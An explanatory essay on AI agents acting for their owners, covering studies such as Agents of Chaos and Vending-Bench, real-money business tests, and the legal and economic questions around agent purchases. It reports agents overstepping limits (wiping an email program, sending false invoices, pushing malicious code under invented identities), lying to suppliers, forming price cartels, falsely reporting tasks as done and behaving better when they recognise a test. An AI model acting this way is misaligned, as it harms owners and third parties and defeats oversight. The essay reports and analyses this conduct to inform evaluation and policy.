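Ash, the agent that wiped its email program, had promised a researcher that it would keep a secret. The researcher then wanted the email containing the secret deleted, but Ash had no tool for deleting a single message. It suggested resetting the whole program, asked the researcher to confirm, and went ahead without consulting its owner, whose email was disabled as a result. Ash announced that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the message on the provider's website.

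Ash also gave in when someone made it look guilty. It had named six researchers in a public post without asking them, and one complained. The complaint was fair, and Ash's first offer, to remove the name, would have resolved it. But the researcher kept rejecting Ash's offers as too little, so Ash made bigger ones. It deleted names from its memory and finally agreed to leave the server, which would have made it useless to everyone else. Then its owner told it to stay, and it agreed at once. A personal agent could similarly give up its owner's valid refund claim if a seller kept insisting that the claim was unfair.

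The agents also resisted many attempts to misuse them. One refused to pass malicious instructions on to other agents. It also turned down more than 14 versions of a request for restricted technical information that relied on fake signs of authority. Another refused to alter stored emails, although it had the access to do so. Two agents rejected a false message claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts, but they checked by asking the owner's Discord account, which a real impostor would also have controlled. One agent warned another that a researcher was probing them both. The second agent promised to be more careful, but Shapira and colleagues found no record of the promise in its memory files, so the promise may not have lasted beyond that conversation.

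The study was designed to find weaknesses, so it doesn't estimate how often agents fail or list every unsuccessful attempt. Several researchers tried to impersonate an agent's owner before one succeeded. Ash, which ran on Kimi K2.5, appears in seven of the ten failures, but it was also a frequent target, so this isn't a fair comparison of models. The team also didn't follow OpenClaw's security advice not to let people the owner doesn't trust talk to the agent directly. Following that advice blocks many of these routes of attack, but not email.

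Much of the trouble came from people who talked to the agents, but one failure involved no attacker. The team told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it kept replying to messages it had already answered because nobody had told it when to stop. The team spent several days rewording the instructions to fix this. The agents rarely started work on their own and usually asked for detailed instructions, even when their owners had told them to act independently.

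### A $2 fee reported to the FBI

An agent can also go badly wrong when nobody is trying to mislead it. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), models ran a simulated vending machine. Each model started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It found suppliers, ordered stock by email, set prices and told a second agent to refill the machine. Another model wrote the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculated sales from price, weather and the day of the week.

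A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, which took 5 to 10 hours and covered as many as 222 simulated days. It ended early if the model couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was the value of the business at the end:

net worth = cash in hand + cash in the machine + unsold stock at wholesale prices

Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its worst run ended with $476 and no sales. The person thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt no matter how often they repeated the task.

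Sonnet's shortest run started to go wrong when the model treated an order as delivered before the goods had come, so its attempts to fill the machine failed. It had also misread the rules to mean that ten days without a sale would end the business. It looked for a support team that didn't exist, wrote urgent emails to imaginary executives and declared the business closed.

The simulation kept charging the daily $2 fee. Sonnet treated this as theft and emailed the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center to report an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". The email was simulated, so nothing reached the FBI. Whenever Sonnet stopped using its tools, an automatic message told it to continue its mission. It replied that the business was dead and that only law enforcement could deal with it. At one point it claimed that $24 had been stolen, which was twelve days of the fee.

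The legal threats came from a different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. It had checked its stock once, just before a delivery arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken $272.50 and sent nothing. It wrote every day and cut the deadline it gave the supplier from 30 days to one second. By then it was demanding $30,926.50, more than 100 times the price of the order. Later it planned a lawsuit and a press campaign, and raised its damages estimate to $54,520.50.

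Both runs went wrong because of the same small mistake. The suppliers' emails gave an expected delivery date, and the models assumed the goods would be there that morning, though they could arrive later in the day. Checking again in the afternoon would have solved the problem. A personal agent could easily make the same mistake about a parcel and demand a refund from a shop that had done nothing wrong.

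Lost memory doesn't explain these breakdowns well, though it does explain the deletion of Yue's email. Sonnet stopped making sales an average of 51 days after its context window had filled up, while Haiku stopped 24 days before its own filled up. One plausible explanation is that a model rereads its own earlier messages, so each complaint about the missing goods makes the next one look better founded, even though nobody has checked the stock again. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early Google model, gave up in one run, but after looking at the date on a delivery email, it restocked the machine and made some sales.

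The automatic messages may have made matters worse, since they prompted the model to continue without identifying the problem. A human owner who was reading the agent's emails would have noticed one to the FBI. But an owner whose agent works overnight might not see the first threat until the agent had sent several more.

### Newer models run the business better but lie to suppliers

These breakdowns seem to have largely disappeared from the strongest models. *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder version from Andon Labs, the company Backlund and Petersson founded. It simulates a full year and scores models by their final bank balance. It includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers demanding refunds, based partly on what the company learned from running real vending machines. The best models work at a steady rate all year, with no sign of the decline seen in earlier ones.

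Gemini 4 Carbon led in November 2026 with $16,484, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Grok 4.3, a weaker model, finished with an average of $35, less than a tenth of what it started with. Averages over five or six runs can miss rare breakdowns. If a model broke down in one run out of 20, six runs would include no breakdown about 74% of the time.

The more common problem now is how the models make money. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) examined the models' emails, notes and reasoning, and counted a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or had clearly made the number up. Some of the misconduct below comes from a competitive version of the test, in which several models run vending machines at the same location.

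| Model | Average balance after a year | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six competitive games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected price-fixing but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

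In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda, and its supplier refused to lower the price to $1.00. It then told a competing supplier that it currently paid $1.00, and the competitor matched the invented price. The agent that phoned a journalist's internet provider tried the same trick and failed.

This is a different problem from the report to the FBI. Opus 5.5 knew the true price, so checking the facts again wouldn't have helped. It pursued its goal too far. It was told to maximise profit and that it would be judged only on its bank balance. An owner who tells an agent to get the lowest possible price gives it a similar goal, though most owners would presumably object to some ways of reaching it. GPT-6 Astra earned the most of the five without lying, so lying wasn't necessary to make a high profit.

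Newer models aren't consistently more honest either. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier models, but that the later Fable 5 behaved worse again and rationalized its misconduct. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had caught lying to suppliers. Owners therefore can't assume that an update will improve an agent's conduct along with its results.

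In the competitive games, agents also face pressure from other agents. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in the game with Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. The market experiments described earlier mostly measured how good a deal each agent got, but in these games the agents could also agree on prices at the expense of customers who had no part in the conversation.

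### Agents with real money

Several recent tests have involved real people, who, unlike simulated suppliers, can be harmed when a model lies to them. In September, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) described a test in which seven agents each got $300, a Mac mini and the instruction to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they sent 2,797 spam emails and earned nothing. After email providers blocked its messages, Qwen 3.8, a Chinese model, billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs immediately cancelled all the invoices. Another agent collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them so many unwanted emails that one recipient complained publicly.

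The block on Qwen's email was only an obstacle to get around, like the gym's limit on advance bookings. But the agents were persistent only some of the time. Almost all of them chose to sleep for most of the test, one for more than 40 hours in a row. An agent that runs out of ideas still isn't safe, because a few hours of activity were enough to bother hundreds of people.

Andon Labs set clearer limits when it had three models start five businesses each with $1,000 apiece. The rules banned unsolicited messages to potential customers and required easy refunds, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. All 15 businesses lost money. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists the sales and losses of each, which give these totals:

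| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra won by doing almost nothing. Andon Labs attributed its inactivity more to pessimism than to data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026). Claude would have won easily if the measure had been sales. An agent that gives up too soon is also a poor assistant, but its owner loses less than the owner of an agent that sends false invoices. The two tests used different models, so it is impossible to tell from the results how much of the difference came from the rules.

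The most serious example comes from safety testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute. *'Going rogue'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that some of the agents the institute was testing took harmful action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. A human maintainer spotted the code and rejected it. The institute said this was the first time it had seen such risks so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

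MJ Rathbun also pressured a volunteer who had rejected its code, but it did so with an angry article, and its code was harmless. The institute's example is worse because it involved deliberate deception. It also weakens one possible defence of MJ Rathbun's model, that only an eccentric personality file could lead an agent to treat a maintainer as an obstacle. Still, safety testers often give agents unusually hard or adversarial tasks, so their agents may have had more reason to cheat than an agent booking a dental appointment.

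### Checking whether an agent has finished

Owners also need to know whether an agent will tell them when something has stopped it, because if it reports success, they have no reason to look for the problem. *Agents of Chaos* describes several false reports, including Ash's about the deleted secret. The small model that never booked a customer's flight made a similar mistake.

Microsoft's ThinkingBox, a set of tests released to the public in October, checks the records an agent leaves behind and any side effects, and ignores what the agent says it has done. It then tests whether the agent can succeed 20 times in a row. *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) describes the method. Requiring 20 successes in a row is demanding, but reasonable for an agent that repeats the same job every day. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time would complete all 20 attempts only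 about 36% of the time.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 made some false claims about its work in programming tests. It described its solutions with slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the differences mattered. Peralice found this only on closer inspection. The model had at first looked far more honest than earlier ones, cheating in about 10% of attempts across one set of tasks, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. Peralice calls the findings very tentative, since the work took only a couple of days.

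### Models that know they are being tested

A model can behave differently if it recognises a test. When Peralice added a line to one task saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. If this holds more widely, safety tests will make some new models look better than they are in ordinary use.

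Anthropic has reported a related problem with Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the company's automated audits, readings from inside the model suggested that it had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gives little idea of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, it is hard to know how much to adjust the other results in Anthropic's safety report.

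The error can go in either direction. Fable 5.2 also recognised Vending-Bench 2 and recalled details from the paper about it. It suspected that complaints and supplier bankruptcies were part of the test, placed only small orders and paid about 40% more than necessary for its goods. It came twelfth, with $9,628. Andon Labs thought its caution was only part of the reason. A model that believes its suppliers are imaginary may also lie to them more readily than to a real business, in which case the simulation would exaggerate its dishonesty.

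Using real money removes some of this doubt, but the tests still differ from ordinary use. Few owners tell an agent to make as much money as possible, and few have twenty researchers trying to trick it. But ordinary owners keep their agents running for months and rarely read the logs. The experiments are therefore more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for estimating how often it will.

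A test closer to everyday use would simulate problems such as a parcel that arrives a few hours late, a shop that wrongly refuses a refund, or a full waitlist. It would run each scenario hundreds of times, with no one trying to provoke the agent, and count how often the agent made a threat, told a lie or used access it hadn't been given. It should also count how often the agent gave up on a valid claim. Otherwise, an agent that took GPT-6.2 Astra's approach to business would get a perfect score even if it gave up on valid claims.

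## Who is responsible for what an agent does: Amazon v. Perplexity and consumer law

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity for letting its Comet browser's AI agent shop on Amazon for customers. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to use an identifier that would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon had then tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, but neither kept the agent out.

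Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal law against accessing a computer without authorisation. Amazon's best argument is that a shop has the right to refuse software it doesn't want, and can't use that right if the software looks like an ordinary customer. Perplexity's best argument is that customers may choose who shops for them, and that the agent acted only on their orders and in their own accounts.

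### The rulings so far

In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily banned Perplexity's agent from customers' Amazon accounts. She wrote that it entered them "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (order quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*). The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the ban while it considered the case. Civil liberties groups, including the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, filed briefs for Perplexity, and a news publishers' association filed one for Amazon. At the hearing Judge Eric Tung suggested comparing the customer to someone who gives Perplexity a key, and said much of the case depended on finding the right analogy (report carried by Stockopedia).

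On 4 August, the appeals court lifted the ban because it concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, enters Amazon's computers. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that the Comet browser runs on the customer's computer. The agent sends screenshots of the Amazon page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but only the browser contacts Amazon. The agent can't be the intruder either, because the law applies to people and the agent "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

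Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the agent "uniquely reckless". The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The ban therefore stays lifted while the case continues in the lower court.

The court was probably right about hacking. A shop can turn away a friend whom a customer has sent with a shopping list, but the friend doesn't commit burglary by coming in. Amazon has the better argument about the identifier, since a right to refuse agents is of little use if agents don't have to identify themselves.

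The court did not rule on other kinds of claim, and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asks what this means for Perplexity's users. If the customer is the one entering the site, Amazon might pursue the customer. Goldman thinks it would be bad if people had to check every site's terms before sending an agent there, but he sees why the law might support a shop that has clearly prohibited agents.

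The ruling may not protect Muse or Dots, which can use browsers in their makers' clouds. WSGR Data Advisor advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the sites their agents visit. Gemini can work in the owner's Chrome browser or in a remote one, so Google's legal risk for the same errand could depend on which browser Gemini uses. That possible difference gives companies a reason to run agents on owners' computers, although a separate machine in the cloud can be safer for the owner's files.

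### When an agent's purchase binds its owner

An owner who lets an agent click "buy" has almost certainly made a contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which every US state except New York has adopted, covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. Under the federal E-SIGN Act (2000), a court can't reject a contract just because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

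Under the official commentary on the 1999 act, the program is a tool, and whoever uses it is responsible for the results. That is harder to accept when a model has chosen the product, the shop and the price, perhaps against its owner's instructions, than it was when a program simply reordered printer paper whenever stocks ran low.

Ordinary agency law has a more detailed answer, but it assumes that the agent is a person who can be made to pay for breaking an instruction. Suppose an employer tells an assistant to spend at most $200 on a coat, and the assistant orders one for $350. If the employer gave the shop good reason to think the assistant could spend that much, the employer has to pay, but can claim the loss from the assistant. Otherwise the employer can refuse to pay, and the shop can claim against the assistant.

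The law firm Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* raises the question of whether an AI agent is an "agent" in law at all, since it has no legal personality. Nobody can sue software, and it has no money, so the loss has to fall on the owner, the shop or the company that supplied the agent. A court would probably hold the owner to the purchase of the $350 coat, because the shop could see the order but not the owner's limit. The buyer who came for Matt Robb's keyboard could make a similar argument, since Muse's messages came from Robb's account. An owner would have a better defence if the mistake was obvious to the seller, as with an order for 1,000 coats, or if the seller had planted instructions for the agent to find.

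### An agent that steers its own owner

A human agent also owes loyalty to the person they act for, and can't secretly take a commission from the other side. Software owes no such duty, and the company behind it may earn money from sellers. The UK's competition and consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), warned in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) that an agent might not be a "faithful servant", and could steer people towards products that earn a business more but suit them less.

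Steering by an agent is harder to notice than steering by a shop. A shopper on a website can see that the expensive coat is at the top of the page, but someone whose agent buys the coat for them may never see the alternatives. An agent that remembers its owner's habits could also learn which offers they accept without checking. In Project Deal, people mostly didn't notice when they had a weaker bargaining agent, and a disloyal one might be just as hard to detect.

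The CMA also sees large benefits. Comparing tariffs, cancelling subscriptions and pursuing complaints take time and confidence, so people with the least time or confidence tend to get worse deals. An agent that keeps checking for better deals could help them most. But if they can't move the agent's memory to a competitor, they may stay with it even after its advice gets worse.

The CMA's analysis includes a hypothetical agent that manages someone's shopping, subscriptions and bills. The suggested safeguards include disclosing incentives and business ties, asking before high-risk actions, keeping detailed logs, and settling who is liable if the agent goes beyond its instructions. Disclosure alone probably won't protect owners much, since few will read a list of commercial partners. Outsiders could test whether the agent steers owners toward sellers that pay a commission by repeating the same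 request and changing only which seller pays one.

The CMA says an agent that steers or misleads people in ways that harm their economic interests is likely to break existing UK law. When Muse launched in the UK on 24 November, the CMA (2026) said Meta had changed its terms to make them fairer after several weeks of discussions, but didn't say what had changed. It said terms should contain no surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong, and that it would review how Muse works in practice. It has not announced any penalty over Muse.

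### Who pays for a mistaken purchase

US law limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. For debit cards the limit is also $50 if the customer reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of it, but it rises if they report it later. These rules were written to deal with theft, whereas someone who gives an agent a card and asks for a coat has authorised it to buy one. If the agent buys the wrong coat, the card company would probably still treat the purchase as authorised.

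The debit card rules are especially strict when a customer lets someone else use their card. If a relative spends more than the customer allowed, the customer is liable until they tell the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. The rule refers to a person, so it may not cover software, but a bank could easily argue that it should. Card companies let customers dispute a charge when goods don't arrive or differ from their description, but neither ground applies if the shop delivered exactly what the agent ordered.

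In the UK, banks and other payment companies generally bear the cost of unauthorised payments. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that an owner who gives an agent £100 a month hasn't specifically approved any one payment, so it is unclear which payments count as unauthorised. It suggests that regulators might divide authorisation into stages, starting with permission to act within set limits.

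Another law firm, Freshfields (2026), discusses the UK's refund rules for people tricked into making a bank transfer as a possible model. The sending and receiving payment companies split the refund equally, up to a total of £85,000. This would suit cases where a scammer's hidden text made an agent send money. It would suit an agent's mistaken purchase less well, because neither the shop that supplied what was ordered nor its bank did anything wrong.

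The UK's Financial Conduct Authority said in March that it would consider whether payments made by agents need new rules (Payment Expert, 2026). In November it warned technology companies that calling themselves technology providers doesn't exempt them from financial regulation if their agents provide regulated services (The News International, *Meta’s Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight*, 2026).

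Private protection fills part of the gap. Link, the Stripe service that Muse can use, covers some returns, which might help an owner whose agent bought the wrong coat. Its other protections don't address an agent's mistakes.

Agent makers could offer a more direct guarantee by refunding any purchase that contradicted a clear instruction. If an agent got one purchase in 1,000 wrong and the average loss was $50, the guarantee would cost 5 cents a purchase. A company could easily include that in its subscription price, whereas a single $350 mistake could strain an owner's budget for the month. Some owners would claim to have given instructions they never gave, but the company could usually check those claims against the agent's log.

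### Harm to someone outside the deal

Someone who loses a place on a waitlist to another person's agent has no contract with that person, the agent's maker or the company that built the model. To win a claim, they would usually have to show that one of the three was careless, broke a specific law or supplied a defective product.

The owner is the easiest target. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, if a US owner's agent cancelled a stranger's gym booking, the owner would be the one who had entered the gym's system. But hacking law requires intent, and an owner who had only asked for a better place could say they never intended the cancellation. Carelessness might be easier to prove against an owner who switched off approval prompts or, like MJ Rathbun's owner, told the agent not to ask.

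A California law in force since January 2026, AB 316, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't divide responsibility among them, and they can still argue that they took reasonable care or that someone else was at fault.

The Perplexity ruling left such claims open, so companies that make agents can't rely on it for protection. Goldman recalls Ticketmaster's 2007 case against RMG, which made software that brokers used to buy up scarce tickets. Ticketmaster won on several grounds, even though it was the brokers who used the software. He expects courts to look more closely at how much agent makers help their users, and to reach inconsistent results.

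The EU is making it easier to bring claims against software makers. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and doesn't require the injured person to prove carelessness. It covers injury, damaged property and destroyed data, so it would not help someone who had lost a gym class or whose reputation an agent had attacked. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which may exempt some OpenClaw code, but not a company that sells an agent built on it.

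The rules are clearest for agents that businesses use. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says that a UK business is responsible for its AI agent just as it is for an employee, even if another company built the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia likewise made an airline pay for its chatbot's wrong advice about fares. There is no equivalent guidance on when private owners are responsible for an agent they bought from Meta or OpenAI.

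It would be sensible to hold owners responsible for the orders they give and the safeguards they switch off, and agent makers responsible for conduct that an ordinary owner couldn't have foreseen. The model's maker should share the agent maker's responsibility if it knew the model tended to behave that way and didn't warn the companies using it. A website should be responsible to its own customers if it failed to check who was cancelling. But few people would sue anyone over a gym class, so regulators will probably have to deal with small harms that affect many people.

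### Saying that a caller is an agent, and tracing its owner

Some laws already require disclosure. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. A 2019 California law forbids using a bot to mislead someone online about whether it is human in order to encourage a sale or purchase. In the UK, the CMA tells businesses to disclose an AI agent if knowing about it might affect a customer's decisions, but that guidance isn't aimed at a customer's agent writing to a business.

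These rules concern misleading a person, so they don't settle what an agent must tell Amazon's website. They also don't require an agent to name its owner, so a dealer who learns that a car buyer is an AI still doesn't know who is responsible for its promises.

An agent can identify itself to a website with a user-agent string, the identifier in the Amazon dispute. This is a line of text that a browser sends with each request, and any program can copy another's. Web Bot Auth makes impersonation harder. The agent's maker signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature with the matching public key. The signature shows which company's agent is making the request, but not which user it is acting for.

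*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes a digital credential that links an agent to its owner and lists what the agent may do. An agent moving a dental appointment could then prove that it acts for a registered patient and that it may change bookings but not read medical records. The CMA expects agents to need reliable proof of identity and authority, and suggests that the UK's digital identity scheme could help provide it.

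The main privacy objection to a fixed identifier is that it would let shops follow the same owner from site to site. A seller that saw someone's agent check a flight 40 times might guess that the owner was desperate to travel. A separate credential for each site would make tracking across sites harder.

Exclusion is a harder problem, because an agent that identifies itself is easier to block. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity shows why an agent maker might not want its agent to identify itself. A shop could admit only agents from companies that pay it, which would shut out a home-made OpenClaw agent even if it behaved well. A blind customer who uses an agent because the shop's website doesn't work with a screen reader could lose access, and someone without official documents might be unable to get a credential.

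A reasonable compromise would be for the agent to disclose that it is an AI and carry a credential proving that some organisation knows who its owner is. The organisation would reveal the owner's name only if a court ordered it, much as a car's number plate lets the authorities trace the owner without showing their name to other drivers. Websites that accepted these credentials could be required not to reject agents merely for being automated, but could still limit how often an agent checks for a free table. Someone like MJ Rathbun's owner could still leave the credential out, but a site that hosts automated accounts could require one before an agent publishes anything about a named person.

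### A flight booked for the wrong date

Suppose an owner in the US asks an agent for a flight to Boston on Friday 12 March 2027. The agent buys a non-refundable $320 ticket for 19 March directly from the airline.

The first thing to check is how long ago the agent booked the ticket. If a customer books directly with an airline at least a week before the flight, US rules require the airline either to allow free cancellation within 24 hours or to hold the fare for 24 hours without payment. Most airlines allow cancellation. An owner who reads the confirmation that evening can probably get the full $320 back, whoever made the mistake. If the agent booked at one in the morning and the owner doesn't check until two days later, the 24 hours have passed.

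After that, the contract probably binds the owner, because the airline sold the ticket that the agent requested. The 1999 act lets people undo some errors they make with a seller's automated system, but only if the system gave them no chance to correct the error, and an airline's page normally shows the date again before payment. The act also refers to an error by the individual, which may not include an error by the individual's own software. A card dispute would probably fail too, since the owner authorised the purchase of a flight and the airline is ready to provide one.

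The owner's remaining options depend on how the mistake happened:

| What went wrong | Who would probably bear the $320 |
|---|---|
| The owner wrote "next Friday" and the agent picked the wrong one | The owner |
| The owner wrote "12 March" and the agent booked the 19th without asking | The owner at first, with a possible claim against the agent's maker |
| The approval prompt showed 19 March and the owner tapped yes | The owner |
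| The airline's page changed the date after the agent had chosen the 12th | The airline, if a log or screenshot proves it |
| Hidden text on another website made the agent buy a stranger's ticket | Unclear, though the owner has a better case for a card refund |

In the second case, the agent maker's terms may limit what a US owner can recover, and $320 is too little to justify hiring a lawyer. A UK owner who booked a similar flight would have no general 14-day right to cancel, because the rules on online purchases largely exempt passenger transport. But the UK owner might have a stronger claim against the agent's maker. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires businesses to provide services with reasonable care and skill, and their terms can't remove that duty. Booking the 19th after a clear request for the 12th looks like a failure of care, and the owner could take the claim to the small claims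 court with the original request and the agent's log as evidence.

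## How cheap, persistent agents differ from human assistants

Most people let small losses go. They keep shoes that don't fit, pay for a gym they no longer visit and stop arguing after the second refusal, because pursuing the matter would probably take more effort than it is worth. That effort has limited how often, how long and how hard people push for what they want. If agents remove this limit, shops, public offices and volunteers will face many more demands than they are set up to handle.

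Small hassles can stop many people from completing a task. Sunstein (2019), in *Sludge and Ordeals*, describes a study of mail-in rebates, which give customers money back after they send in a form. Participants put their chance of sending it within 30 days at about 80%, but only 31% did. Reminders made no difference. Removing the requirement to print and sign a page raised the figure to about 54%. An agent could presumably send the form for nearly everyone.

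Economists expect something similar. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents will sharply reduce transaction costs, the costs of using a market, such as finding prices, bargaining and checking that the other side keeps its word. Agents can keep trying after repeated failures, bargain with many sellers at once, and start looking in January 2026 for a summer 2027 holiday rental. The paper is mostly theory, and one of its five authors works for Amazon, which has an interest in how agents shop.

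### Why an agent keeps asking for $40

Suppose a shop has refused an owner a $40 refund, and a further email has a 5% chance of changing its mind. That email is worth 5% of $40, or $2. A human assistant who earns $24 an hour and needs 20 minutes to write it costs $8, so the owner should drop the claim. If an agent sends the email for 10 cents, it is worth continuing until the chance falls below 0.25%, because 0.25% of $40 is 10 cents. In general:

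lowest chance worth trying = cost of one email ÷ refund

Paying a human assistant to pursue a $40 claim is worthwhile only if the chance of success is at least 20%. An agent can keep pursuing the same claim when the chance is only 0.25%, odds at which a human assistant would be worth paying only if the claim were worth at least $3,200.

The number of emails depends on how quickly the chance of success falls. The table is based on the assumptions that each refusal halves this chance and that the shop spends $5 reading and answering each email. The averages take into account that the agent stops once it succeeds.

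| Cost of one email | Emails sent if the shop keeps refusing | Average refund won | Shop's average handling cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 (human assistant) | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| $0.80 | 2 | $2.95 | $9.75 |
| $0.10 | 5 | $3.76 | $23.50 |
| $0.01 | 8 | $3.85 | $37.07 |

Cutting the agent's price from 10 cents to one cent adds three emails, which raise the average refund by about 10 cents and the shop's costs by nearly $14. At one cent, refusing costs the shop about $41 on average, including the refunds it eventually pays, so it would save money by paying the $40 immediately, however weak the claim. If each refusal lowered the chance of a refund by only a tenth, even the ten-cent agent would send up to 29 emails. It would get the refund 38% of the time and cost the shop about $104 in handling.

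An agent can get its way without a better argument if refusing it is expensive. But a shop that grants refunds to save the expense of answering emails will soon get requests from customers who have no grounds for a refund.

Now suppose 1,000 refused customers have ten-cent agents. The shop receives about 4,700 emails and spends $23,500 answering them, and the customers win 94 refunds worth about $3,760. At 200 emails a day, its staff need more than 23 working days to answer them all, and someone who writes one clear email about a broken kettle has to wait behind the rest. Each owner gains about $3.29 on average after paying for the agent, so none has a reason to hold back. Shahidi and colleagues describe the same problem in hiring, where cheap, customised cover letters can flood employers and make it harder to pick the right candidate.

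An agent's price strongly affects whether persistence is worthwhile. On Claude Opus 5.5, where the dental errand came to about $2, the first email would only break even. Owners of Muse, Dots or Gemini pay nothing extra for each email within their usage limits, so cost gives them no reason to stop. Some companies also still pay people to do part of the work, and an agent that needs a person to make a call can't keep calling for 10 cents. The start-up Dazzle AI passes certain tasks to human contractors (Сизов, 2026, *Людей дратує коли їм дзвонить ШІ агент, частина компаній повертає людей-операторів*), and another, Duckbill, supplies contractors to other companies' agents for jobs such as phone calls.

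Real agents don't do this calculation unless someone tells them to. An agent told to "get my money back" might send 50 emails or give up after one. The example also leaves out whether the shop was right to refuse. If it owed the customer the $40, it could have avoided the handling costs by paying.

### What else holds a human assistant back

Human assistants get tired and embarrassed, so few would send a fifth email about the same $40. Fewer still would demand more than 100 times the price of a missing order, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did in the vending machine simulation. Scott Shambaugh told Spiers, in *Revenge of the Angry Bot*, that the agent MJ Rathbun was like an angry toddler with full command of English. But tiredness and embarrassment also stop people from making fair demands. Someone who hates haggling may pay more for a car, and a tired customer may accept half of what a shop owes them.

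A human assistant also has a job and a reputation to lose, so employers can keep assistants in line by paying them well, watching their work and firing them if necessary. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work as well on AI agents, which act very fast, on a large scale and for reasons that people can't easily interpret. A bonus doesn't motivate a program. An owner can read the agent's log, but reading every step could take longer than doing the errand, and the log may not show why the agent took a step.

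A company that corrects its model can correct every agent that runs on it. In this respect it has more control than an employer, who can't improve the other assistants by firing one. So far, companies haven't used this control consistently. In the vending tests, some newer Claude models behaved worse than older ones.

Human assistants also know many limits that nobody has told them. Kolt gives the example of an agent told to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months from a $100,000 investment. The instruction doesn't specify which methods are acceptable, or when the agent should come back and ask. Schneier and Raghavan, in *AIs as Modern Genies*, write that ordinary software usually fails by freezing or crashing, while agents increasingly fail by continuing to act. For instance, an insurer's agent told to clear a backlog of claims might deny them all. The paper proposes a "genie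 coefficient" to measure how far an agent's actions depart from what a person meant.

One reader of that essay suggested telling agents not to do anything that no reasonable person would want. This is worth trying and may work better than listing forbidden actions one by one. But a general reminder might not be enough, because the gym agent cancelled a booking that it had identified as someone else's.

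*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes another proposal, "Law-Following AIs", which are agents that refuse to break the law even when their owners tell them to. Such an agent might refuse to send false invoices, but it would still send 29 polite emails about a refund, because those are legal.

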